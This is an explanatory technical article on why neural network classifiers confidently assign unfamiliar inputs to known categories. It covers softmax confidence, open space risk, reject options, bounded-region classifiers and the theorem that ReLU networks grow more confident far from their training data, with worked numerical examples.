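# Over-broad recognition regions in neural networks: why unfamiliar inputs are confidently assigned to known categories

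## What a recognition region is

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Engineers show it labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It then produces an answer for any input of the right format, including inputs that belong to no category on the list. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learned from images of cats and dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. The network still labels the picture cat or dog, although the picture, which has no defect, belongs to a different task.

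A familiar, or "in-distribution", input comes from the same source as the training examples. An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input comes from another source, and the unfamiliar inputs of most interest here are those that fit none of the categories. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) separates near unfamiliar inputs from far ones in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. For a network that sorts dogs by breed, a dog of a breed it wasn't taught is near, and a screen of static noise is far. Valdenegro-Toro calls far inputs very easy to detect. This is reasonable for a method that measures distance from the training data, but the confidence figure that most classifiers report does not measure distance.

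### From input to confidence

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Layers of arithmetic turn these into features, the numbers that represent the image in the network's inner layers. The network learns its features during training, which keeps whatever helps to separate the labels. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may therefore have features that respond to ear shape but none that respond to wings.

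The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each category. The result is a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If z₁ to z_K are the logits of K categories, the probability of category k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The network's answer is the category with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence. The same steps, from features to logits to probabilities, apply outside image recognition. For example, *C²T-OpenMax* (2026) uses them to identify WiFi transmitters by their radio signals.

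The division makes the probabilities sum to one, so with K categories the highest probability cannot be below 1/K. For a network that classifies only cats and dogs, this minimum is 0.5. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do logits of −8 and −10. If very low logits for both categories indicated that an input resembled neither cats nor dogs, the softmax probabilities would not preserve that information.

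*SmoothOperator* (2026) formally describes the output as the probability of a category given the input and given that the right answer is on the list. Valdenegro-Toro calls the second condition the closed set assumption. Training builds in this assumption because every training example has a label from the list, and the procedure pushes the probability of that label towards one. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) observes that this leaves no "none of the above" option, and that the network can be arbitrarily confident about the category of a highly anomalous input.

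The word "confidence" suggests more than the number supports, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings about this from a decade of papers. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) describe softmax confidence as a relative score that measures how well one category does against the others on the list. They trained a classifier on photographs of 50 aircraft variants and withheld another 50. The usual remedy is to reject pictures that score below a minimum confidence. This rejected 47.5 percent of the pictures of the trained variants, but still accepted 86.9 percent of the pictures of withheld variants that scored 0.9 or higher.

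### Decision regions and recognition intervals

The decision region of a category is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that category. When inputs are measured by a single quantity, this region is a range of values, called a recognition interval. For example, if a machine separates cherries from apples by diameter, with the cut at four centimetres, its recognition interval for "apple" is all diameters above four centimetres. The machine would therefore also classify a watermelon as an apple.

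A region is over-broad when it also includes inputs unlike any training example of its category, and the classifier confidently assigns them to that category. Open space risk is a measure of this, based on the part of a category's region that lies far from all known examples. An older name for the fault is "overgeneralization". Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, attributes it to classifiers dividing the whole input space among the categories they were trained on. Spigler trained a simple classifier on handwritten zeros and sixes, then showed it a nine, which it classified as a six. In another test, the training points for three categories lay on three thin rings in a plane. An ordinary classifier divided the entire plane into three regions, so almost all of each region lay off the ring that defined it.

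The disproportion is far greater with images. Random pixel values almost never form a recognisable picture, as Spigler points out, so meaningful images occupy a tiny part of the space a classifier has to divide. The classifier assigns the rest to the known categories too, which is why it can confidently label "fooling images" that people can't recognise.

Some networks cannot form a closed boundary around a category. In *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?* (1998), Gori and Scarselli proved this for a basic type of network with smooth S-shaped units. If such a network has no more hidden units than inputs, its separating surfaces are open and cannot enclose typical clusters of data. More hidden units make closed surfaces possible, but checking whether a given network's surfaces are closed is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently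 in every case. Gori and Scarselli concluded that these networks are unsuitable for tasks that require reliably rejecting inputs that belong to none of the known categories.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose a sensor returns a single number x, and the objects it measures belong to two equally common categories, "low" and "high". Values in each category follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the mean is −1 for low objects and +1 for high objects. Bishop's textbook describes two ways to calculate the probability of each category from x. One is to model the values each category produces and apply Bayes' theorem, and the other is to fit the category probabilities directly, as a neural network does. In this example Bayes' theorem gives the exact probabilities, which are what a perfect network would compute.

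The quantity to find is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "high" divided by the probability of "low". The categories are equally common, so only the two densities matter:

log [ exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) ] = [ (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² ] / 2 = 2x

The x² terms cancel, leaving a straight line with no upper limit. The probability of "high" is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), so the boundary lies at zero and the recognition interval for "high" is every positive number. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto derive the same cancellation for any number of measurements, provided that both categories have the same spread.

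| x | Probability of "high" | Density of "high" at x | Density of "low" at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00013 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The most typical high object, at x = 1, gets a confidence of 0.88. A reading of 10 gets a confidence of nearly 1, although high objects practically never produce one. At a billion readings a second, a value that large would take nearly three centuries to appear, on average. Low objects are about 485 million times less likely to produce it, and the confidence reflects only this ratio.

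The arithmetic is correct. If every object is either low or high, "high" is the best answer at x = 10. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the object is neither. Suppose instead that one object in a hundred is neither, with values spread evenly between −20 and 20. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "high" at x = 10 is then about two in a quadrillion, and "neither" has nearly all the rest. At x = 1, the probability of "neither" is only a tenth of a percent, so adding it hardly changes the results for ordinary readings. But the one percent and the even spread are both invented, and no number of low and high examples would be enough to estimate them.

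According to lecture slides from NYU, fitting the category probabilities directly saves the work of modelling which inputs are common, but the resulting model cannot detect outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-and-dog network may confidently mislabel an airplane that happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs. They see no simple fix, because the training never required the network to learn features that distinguish airplanes from both animals.

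### How the failure differs from other errors

An ordinary mistake confuses two known categories. In the worked example, about 16 percent of high objects return a value below zero, and the classifier calls them low. The correct category is one the classifier knows, and close to the boundary a confidence near 0.5 gives some warning. The cleverhans blog post *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019) distinguishes such an ambiguous input, which resembles training points from several categories, from an outlier. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, were on average less certain about photographs that showed several objects from the known categories at once, even though these came from the same collection as the training data. Doubt about the label is therefore a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar.

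Poor calibration is a mismatch between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. The low-and-high classifier is well calibrated on familiar inputs, where it is right 88 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.88, but it still fails at x = 10. Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides all logits by a constant. Dividing by 2 here would lower the confidence at x = 10 only to 0.99995, leave the boundary where it was, and spoil the calibration on familiar inputs. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that calibration changes what the confidence number means without checking whether the input belongs to the category. If an input belongs to no category, every answer is wrong, so the calibrated confidence would be zero, which softmax cannot produce.

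An adversarial example is a familiar input that someone has altered very slightly to push it across a nearby boundary. For example, changing a reading from 0.05 to −0.05 turns "high" into "low". The reading of 10, by contrast, lies so far from the boundary that no tiny change would alter the answer, and it can occur without tampering. The two problems can overlap, since cleverhans notes that manipulated inputs may also lie outside the region covered by the training data.

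Overfitting means that a network has learned accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the categories it was trained on. The worked example shows that over-broad recognition regions can occur without overfitting, because its classifier comes from the true distributions and has no training set to overfit. Real networks can also be accurate on known classes yet confident about unfamiliar inputs. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports on an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors that identifies plant diseases by their vapours. Every classifier tested reached an accuracy between 0.986 and 0.996 on the known classes. When the researchers withheld the pathogens *Cylindrocarpon* and *Rhizoctonia* from training, the network was more confident about them than about the classes it had learned.

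### ARTMAP-FD, a network that can abstain

In the 1990s, engineers were building classifiers that could decline to classify an input. Carpenter, Rubin and Streilein (1997), in *Threshold Determination for ARTMAP-FD Familiarity Discrimination*, described a hypothetical network trained on radar reflections from ten types of aircraft. The network should identify those ten types correctly and abstain when a reflection comes from a type it was not trained on. They remarked that most networks of the time identified types but did not abstain.

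The ARTMAP-FD network (FD stands for "familiarity discrimination") groups similar training examples into clusters. For each cluster, it stores the smallest and largest value of every measurement, which together form a box that just encloses the examples. The network assigns a new input to the best-matching cluster. The input's familiarity is 1 if it lies inside that cluster's box, and falls in proportion to how far its measurements lie outside. If the familiarity is below a set threshold, the network gives no answer. In the low-and-high example, a thousand training values for "high" would typically run from about −2 to 4, so a reading of 10 would fall well outside the box. The recognition interval now has two ends, set by the smallest and largest training values and the margin that the threshold allows.

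In 1998 Granger, Grossberg and colleagues, in *Familiarity Discrimination of Radar Pulses*, tested the network on recorded pulses from twelve ship radars. They trained it on nine radars at a time. It accepted 95 percent of new pulses from those nine and only 2 percent of pulses from the other three. When they trained it on 18 of 36 simulated aircraft shapes and showed it a single view of each target, it accepted 77 percent of the familiar shapes and 24 percent of the unfamiliar ones. A hundred successive views of each target improved these figures to 99 and 6 percent. The ship-radar result benefited from a threshold-setting method that needs examples of classes missing from the training set, and a system in the field may not have such examples.

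## Defining "too wide"

The ARTMAP-FD network enclosed its training examples in a box, but its designers had to choose how far outside the box an input could fall before the network abstained. Some margin is necessary because new examples of a category differ from the old ones. A definition of "too wide" therefore has to separate reasonable generalisation from generalisation that the examples don't support.

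### Open space risk

The best-known definition comes from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They describe a classifier that learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds by placing a plane between them. The classifier labels any raccoon on the dogs' side of the plane a dog, however far it lies from the training examples. Scheirer and colleagues call the part of the space far from all known examples "open space", and they measure how much of it the classifier assigns to a category.

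Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier assigns input x to the category and 0 if it does not. Let S be a ball large enough to hold the category's training examples together with the open space O around them. The open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The top integral is the volume of open space assigned to the category, and the bottom one is the total volume assigned to it. A risk of 0 means the whole region lies near known examples, and a risk close to 1 means almost none of it does. The formula doesn't specify how far from the known examples open space begins. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, put a small ball of radius r around every training example and count everything outside the balls as open space.

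Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, imagine a classifier that sorts fruit by weight after seeing apples of 0.2 and 0.25 kg and watermelons of 5.25 and 7.3 kg. It places the boundary at 2.75 kg, so it would call a 50 kg fruit a watermelon. Suppose the scale goes up to 50 kg and r is 1 kg. The recognition interval for "watermelon" is 47.25 kg long, and only 4 kg of it lies within 1 kg of an example, so the open space risk is 43.25/47.25, or 0.92. If the scale went up to 500 kg, the risk would be 0.99.

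Shrinking the region lowers the risk but may exclude real members of the category. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define the task as minimising a sum:

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

R_E is the error on the training data, which include examples of other known categories, and λ sets how much that error counts. Minimizing the sum can produce a region that is too narrow. A watermelon region made up only of the two intervals within 1 kg of the examples has no open space risk and makes no training errors, so it minimizes the sum. But it would reject a watermelon of 4 kg, and also one of 6.28 kg, which falls in the narrow gap between the two intervals. The designer has to prevent such solutions by restricting which functions f are allowed, and the formula leaves that choice open as well.

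Scheirer and colleagues justified using volume by the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to prefer one. They reasoned that every label is equally likely far from all data. Because a probability cannot be spread evenly over an infinite space, they limited the calculation to a large ball and made the risk proportional to volume. They called their formula "only one theoretical possibility". It does not account for how serious different errors are or how common each category is, and they pointed out that including these would require further assumptions about the unknown classes.

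### Membership that falls with distance

Open space risk is a measure of a region that already exists. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) gives a condition that a designer can build into a classifier from the start, the "compact abating probability". It requires the probability of belonging to a category to fall as an input moves away from the known data into open space. A threshold on that probability then produces a bounded region, because only inputs within a limited distance of the known data can exceed it.

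Bendale and Boult built a classifier of this kind. It computes the average of each category's training examples and measures the distance d from a new input to that average, after a linear transformation that it has learned. Apart from a constant factor, the input's membership is

1 − d/τ

which is positive only when d is less than τ. If no category gives a positive value, the answer is "unknown". Bendale and Boult also proved a more general result. If a designer adds up several functions that meet the condition, with no negative weights, some threshold will bring the open space risk down to any chosen level, including zero. They added a warning that at the zero-risk threshold the classifier may generalise very little or not at all, which is the watermelon problem again.

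They also warned that rejecting low scores does not by itself limit open space risk. Rejecting inputs with low softmax confidence does not limit it, because that confidence can stay near one far from all the data. In their test on ImageNet pictures, setting a minimum softmax confidence worked about as badly as never rejecting anything. In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown categories, the bounded classifier improved on the ordinary nearest-average classifier by almost 74 percent.

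### Chow's reject option

Minimum-confidence rules are much older than this literature. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best possible rule for when a classifier should decline to answer, which is to reject an input when its largest category probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow also worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises.

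The sensor that sorts objects into "low" and "high" has readings centred on −1 and +1. The log-odds of "high" are 2x, so the probability of "high" reaches 0.9 at x = ln(9)/2, or about 1.1. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier therefore declines every reading between −1.1 and 1.1. This excludes 52 percent of all objects and reduces the share of all objects it gets wrong from 16 percent to 1.8 percent. The classifier still labels a reading of 10 "high" with near certainty. A threshold strict enough to reject that reading would also reject everything between −10 and 10, which includes practically every object the sensor was built to sort.

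Chow's rule is optimal when the list of categories is complete and their probabilities are correct. Under those assumptions, the only reason to decline to classify an input is that two known categories are both plausible. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, which applies to inputs unlike the training data. On the sensor's scale, ambiguity rejection applies around zero and novelty rejection applies in the tails.

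### Adding "neither" to the example

Chow's reasoning can produce an outer edge too, if "neither" joins the list of categories. Keep the earlier share of one object in a hundred, but spread the readings of such objects evenly between −50 and 50, a density of 0.01. The other 99 percent divide equally between low and high. The best answer for a reading is the category with the largest product of prior (how common it is) and density (how often it gives that reading). "High" gives way to "neither" where the two products are equal:

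0.495 × e^(−(x − 1)²/2) / √(2π) = 0.01 × 0.01

Rearranging gives

(x − 1)² = 2 ln(0.495 / (0.0001 × √(2π))) = 15.2

so x − 1 = 3.9 and the edge is at x = 4.9. The recognition interval for "high", which used to contain every positive number, now runs from 0 to 4.9. The change is fairly abrupt, with the probability of "high" at 96 percent for a reading of 4 and below 1 percent for a reading of 6.

If one object in ten is neither, the left side starts with 0.45 and the right side becomes 0.1 × 0.01. The edge then moves to 4.2. The same calculation works for any other prior:

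| Share of objects that are neither | Upper end of "high" | High objects beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 in a million | 6.8 | 1 in 300 million |
| 0.1% | 5.4 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 1 in 140 |

If the classifier allows for even one stray object in a million, the upper end drops from infinity to 6.8. Raising that share 500,000-fold, to a half, lowers the upper end by only another 3.4. So the upper end is finite because the classifier allows for an alternative, and the exact prior for that alternative matters much less.

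This depends on how quickly the readings thin out. A normal distribution falls so steeply that a small step outwards cancels a large change in the prior. If the readings followed Cauchy distributions, which have much heavier tails, the edge would be near 41 with a prior of 1 percent and near 13 with a prior of 10 percent. Also, "neither" covers only the readings from −50 to 50, so a reading of 51 is again "high" with near certainty.

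For a single sensor, a designer can make the range of "neither" as wide as the instrument's scale. Images are harder because nobody knows the distribution of all the pictures a system might receive. Kardan and Stanley considered training a network with an extra class for everything that belongs to no category, but objected that generating accurate examples for it requires access to the process that produces the real data, and that the class would usually be far larger than the others. A density model, which estimates how common each input is among familiar data, could supply the curve for "high" but not the one for "neither".

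### Which space and which distance

Open space risk also changes with the scale of measurement. If the fruit classifier records the logarithm of the weight, the cut, the fruit and the set of weights within a kilogram of an example all stay the same, and so does every decision the classifier makes. But the logarithm compresses the heavy end of the scale, where most of the open space lies, so the risk drops from 0.92 to 0.77.

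In a neural network, a region can be measured in the space of pixels or in the features of some inner layer. Bendale and Boult proved that if a region has no open space risk after a linear transformation, it has none in the original space, even if the transformation discards some dimensions. If the risk after the transformation is small but not zero, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions. The features of a deep network are not a linear transformation of the pixels, so this proof gives no guarantee about the images.

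Someone also has to decide how quickly membership should fall with distance. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, take this from the data. The probability that a new input belongs with a given training example is

exp(−(d/s)^k)

where d is the distance between them. The method fits s and k to half the distances from that training example to the nearest examples of other categories, so membership fades out roughly halfway to the neighbours. This avoids an arbitrary radius, but it makes the width of a region depend on which other categories happen to be in the training set. A category with no close neighbours gets a large region, even if its own examples are tightly packed.

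In *Beyond the Simplex*, Sharma and Mourya (2026) arranged the categories evenly in feature space and compared several scoring rules on everyday photographs and medical images. A score based on the ratio of distances was typically worse at rejecting unknown classes than scores based on nearest neighbours or logits, so a good arrangement of the known categories was not enough to determine where their regions should end.

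### Whether volume is the right measure

In spaces with many dimensions, unbounded regions are hard to tell apart by volume. Suppose the training data lies in a ball, a second ball with the same centre is twice as wide, and a category covers everything on one side of a plane through the centre. Within the larger ball, the share of the category's volume that lies outside the smaller one is 1 − (1/2)^d in d dimensions. This is 0.5 in one dimension, 0.999 in ten, and within 10⁻³⁰ of 1 in a hundred.

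To avoid this, Scheirer and colleagues replaced the half-space with a slab, the space between two parallel planes. Because a slab of fixed thickness fills a vanishing share of a ball as the ball grows, they concluded that the slab's open space risk is zero. That calculation divides by the volume of the ball, but their own formula divides by the volume assigned to the category. Under that formula the slab's risk also approaches 1, because a slab extends without limit in every direction but one. Later descriptions are also imprecise about the denominator. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) prints the original formula but describes the denominator as the total space, and *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes the risk similarly.

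A more serious objection is that volume does not reflect where unfamiliar inputs fall. Suppose a new kind of object gives sensor readings centred on 3, with the same spread as the others. Ending the "high" interval at 4.9 rather than 50 removes nine tenths of its length, but only 3 percent of the new objects give readings above 4.9. The rest still count as "high". An image classifier could likewise lose nearly all the volume of its recognition regions, which is mostly random noise, and still accept aircraft variants it was never trained on.

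Scheirer and colleagues have a separate measure of how many unknown classes a test contains, which they call openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Openness reflects the number of unknown classes but not how closely they resemble the known ones. For a test like the aircraft one, with 50 variants to recognise and another 50 withheld from training, openness is 18 percent, and it would be the same if the withheld classes were kinds of fruit.

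### Penalising volume during training

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed training classifiers to minimise the volume of input space they assign to known categories. Turner's forum post, *Open-Category Classification*, opens with a passage from a talk about learning the concept of a burrito from five examples. The speaker wants a rule that covers as little area as possible while still including new burritos that aren't exact copies of the examples. Turner's version adds a penalty that grows with the share of the input space assigned to any known category. The classifier then labels inputs "unknown" by default and assigns them to a category only where training examples support it.

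The penalty works alongside two other terms, one for wrong labels and one for complexity. Without the complexity term, the smallest region would be a contorted shape wrapped around the individual training examples. With all three, the classifier may mislabel a few unusual examples to keep a category compact. If more examples of the same kind arrive, the wrong-label term grows until the boundary expands to include them.

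One commenter suggested multiplying the error by the volume, then withdrew the idea. A classifier that answered "unknown" to everything would have zero volume, so the product would be zero however many examples it got wrong. The commenter concluded that the volume penalty has to be added to the error.

The main practical difficulty is computing the volume. This is simple for a decision tree, where each answer corresponds to a set of conditions and one can count the inputs that satisfy them. A neural network that takes colour images has far too many possible inputs to enumerate, and Turner expected random sampling to reveal little. Turner preferred to compress images into a smaller set of features and search there for the outer surface of each category, since almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5 percent of the radius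 contains 99.4 percent of the volume. But the number of probes still grows exponentially with the number of features, and the compression must keep unfamiliar images separate from familiar ones. Turner suggested trying the idea first on input spaces small enough to enumerate, but the post reports no experiment. Even with a perfect estimate of volume, the penalty would do little about the new objects with readings around 3.

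*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) defines risk by the errors a decision may cause, without reference to volume. It uses the probabilities of each known category and of an unknown one to combine the risks of accepting an unknown input, confusing two known categories and rejecting a known input, and adds a penalty for uninformative rejections. A face that matches two enrolled people equally well therefore counts as risky, although it lies close to the known data. The approach covers both ambiguity and novelty, but it needs a prior for the unknown, and its results depend heavily on that prior close to the known data. If the new objects centred on 3 are the only unknown ones and make up 1 percent of all objects, a reading of 3 has an 87 percent probability of being "high". If they make up 10 percent, the probability falls to 38 percent and the best answer changes.

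## Why confidence can grow with distance from the training data

In the "low" and "high" sensor example, confidence kept rising with distance because the log-odds were linear. Many neural networks also become linear far from the training data, however that data is distributed. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018).

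### Networks made of linear pieces

The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its output is max(0, t). Most of the other operations in such a network are weighted sums, which cannot bend a straight line. As long as the same units stay on and the same units stay off, the whole network reduces to one linear formula:

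f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V is a table of weights with one row per category, and a is a list of constants. Each pattern of on and off units holds in a region with flat sides, called a polytope. A network with N units has at most 2^N such patterns, so there are finitely many polytopes, and some must extend to infinity.

A very small network shows the effect. It has one input x and two hidden units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1). Its logit for category A is a − 0.5b − 0.5, and its logit for category B is always 0. The gap between the two logits then has three pieces:

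| Input | Logit of A minus logit of B |
|---|---|
| x below 0 | −0.5 |
| x from 0 to 1 | x − 0.5 |
| x above 1 | 0.5x |

The boundary between the categories is at x = 0.5. Beyond x = 1, the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, so the confidence in A is 1/(1 + e^(−x/2)). That confidence is 0.73 at x = 2, 0.993 at x = 10 and 0.99995 at x = 20. Even if all the training data lay between x = 0 and x = 1, the network's confidence would be higher at x = 20 than at any training input.

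### The proof

Multiplying any input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray from the origin, from one polytope into the next. For an image, this multiplies every pixel value by α. Polytopes are convex, so if two points of the ray lie in the same polytope, everything between them does too. The input therefore cannot return to a polytope it has left. Since there are only finitely many polytopes, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

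In this last polytope, every logit is a straight line in α. The logit of category k is α·s_k + c_k, where the slope s_k depends on the direction of the ray. If category 1 has the steepest slope, its lead over category l is

α(s₁ − s_l) + c₁ − c_l

and the softmax confidence in category 1 is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over l))

where the sum runs over all the other categories. Every lead grows without limit as α increases, so every exponential shrinks towards 0 and the confidence tends to 1. The constants can delay this but cannot prevent it. The winning category is the one with the steepest slope in that direction, even if none of its training examples lie anywhere near the ray.

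The proof needs one slope to be steeper than all the others. Hein and colleagues therefore require that no two categories have the same linear part in any polytope, which means that V has no identical rows. Two categories can still tie along particular rays, but a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of hitting one. The small network breaks the condition for negative x, where both logits are constant, so its confidence in B stays at 0.62 however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking the condition unless its output was constant.

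Their argument applies to any weights that meet the condition, regardless of how they were produced. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) analyzes training and reaches the related result that very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, become linear along every direction from the origin.

Temperature scaling does not change the limit. Dividing the logits by a constant T divides the slopes by T too, so the network reaches the same confidence T times farther out:

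| Distance in the small network | Confidence | Confidence with T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 200 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

Raising the softmax temperature T would only move the problem farther from the training data, and a rule that rejects predictions below a minimum confidence would still fail far enough out, whatever the threshold. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the network's architecture could remove the problem.

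### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

Radial basis function networks, an older design, behave in the opposite way. Each hidden unit responds to the distance between the input and one training example, and its response dies away as that distance grows. With training examples x₁ to x_N, the logit of category k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where α_kl is the weight that category k gives to example l, and γ sets how quickly the response fades. Far from every example all the logits approach zero. The categories then become equally probable, so with K categories the confidence approaches 1/K.

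Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let α be the largest total difference between the weights of any two categories. Every category's probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

For γ = 1, α = 10, ten categories and ε = 0.01, the right side is ln(10/0.0953), or 4.65, so r must be at least 2.2. Beyond that distance, the confidence is within 0.01 of one tenth. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases the minimum distance only to 3.0, because the responses fall so quickly with distance.

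The bound proves that a classifier can have low confidence far from its training data, a property that ReLU networks lack. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) later provided one by joining a classifier to a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Bayesian corrections, such as the one in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), account for uncertainty about the network's weights.

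### Scaling noise until the network is sure

The theorem doesn't give the size of α needed, so Hein and colleagues measured it on trained networks. For each network, they generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest α, of at least 1, that raised the confidence on each image to 99.9 percent. Because scaled noise usually exceeds the range of valid pixel values, they also moved each scaled image back into that range and counted how often the confidence was still above 95 percent.

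| Training data | Median factor | Above 95% confidence after return to the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The factors are modest, and every network reached the target, as the theorem predicts. The same paper introduces ACET, a training method that, like the simpler CEDA, trains networks to have low confidence on noise. ACET raised the CIFAR-10 factor to 45.3 but did not remove the effect.

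### Images cannot be scaled without limit

A valid pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so an image can be scaled up along its ray only until its largest value reaches 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem does not directly apply to images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and in uniform noise at least one of them is almost always close to 1, so such an image can hardly be scaled up at all, let alone by a factor of 1.5.

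The images in the last column of the table are valid, which limits this objection, but they are unusual. At the median CIFAR-10 factor of 8.1, moving the values back into range sets about 88 percent of them to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with coloured specks. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary networks can be confidently wrong about some valid images, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with pictures a camera might produce.

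Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar pictures from ordinary image collections fairly well if it is supposed to be useless far from the training data. Detection is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with 0.5 for guessing. Softmax confidence achieved between 0.75 and 0.99 on common tests, and methods designed to do better typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

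Pearce and colleagues attribute this partly to what deep networks discard. The logit of category i is roughly

‖w_i‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_i

where z is the list of features in the last layer, w_i is the category's list of weights, and θ_i is the angle between them. An unfamiliar picture usually lacks the details that separate the known categories, or combines them in unusual ways, so its features are weaker and point less clearly towards any category. If the weights have length 1 and point in evenly spread directions, and if all the other categories match the input equally badly, the confidence is

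1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is the angle to the best-matching category. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. A typical digit had features of length 9 and a cosine of 0.65, for which the formula gives 0.9999. One item of clothing had a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25. The formula gives 0.61 for it, and the network's actual confidence was 0.56.

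The even spread of the last layer's weights also matters. When Pearce and colleagues fixed these weights in uneven arrangements, the network still classified more than 99 percent of the digits correctly, but its AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing fell from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.74. Ordinary training produces a nearly even spread on its own because that arrangement also lowers the training loss.

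They also trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and gave it 2^27 (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently contained noisy traces of the right digits, which supports the idea that the network filters out most of what it has not learned. But there are 2^81 possible patterns, so the test covered only about one in 18 quadrillion. A random sample of this size shows how the network handles typical patterns but could easily miss rare ones that it would confidently misread.

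The filter also fails on some ordinary pictures. A network trained on three kinds of clothing gave two of four sample digits a confidence of 0.998 or more. To find out why, Pearce and colleagues compared softmax confidence with a score that estimates how common an input's features are in the training data. They trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. On average, they attributed 0.042 of the shortfall in AUROC to features in high-confidence regions beyond the training data, and 0.074 to overlap between the features of unfamiliar and familiar inputs. But for the network trained on clothing, the first cause accounted for 0.097 and the overlap for only 0.015.

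This division depends on how well the second score estimates what is common, and the 0.042 also includes losses from ambiguous familiar inputs. Pearce and colleagues tested only unrelated collections of pictures, not deliberate attacks. Their results suggest that the growth of confidence with distance is the smaller problem for such images, but they do not contradict the theorem.

### Drift towards a constant answer

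Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often move towards the best single prediction it could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common categories, each gets a probability of 0.1, so moving towards these values lowers confidence.

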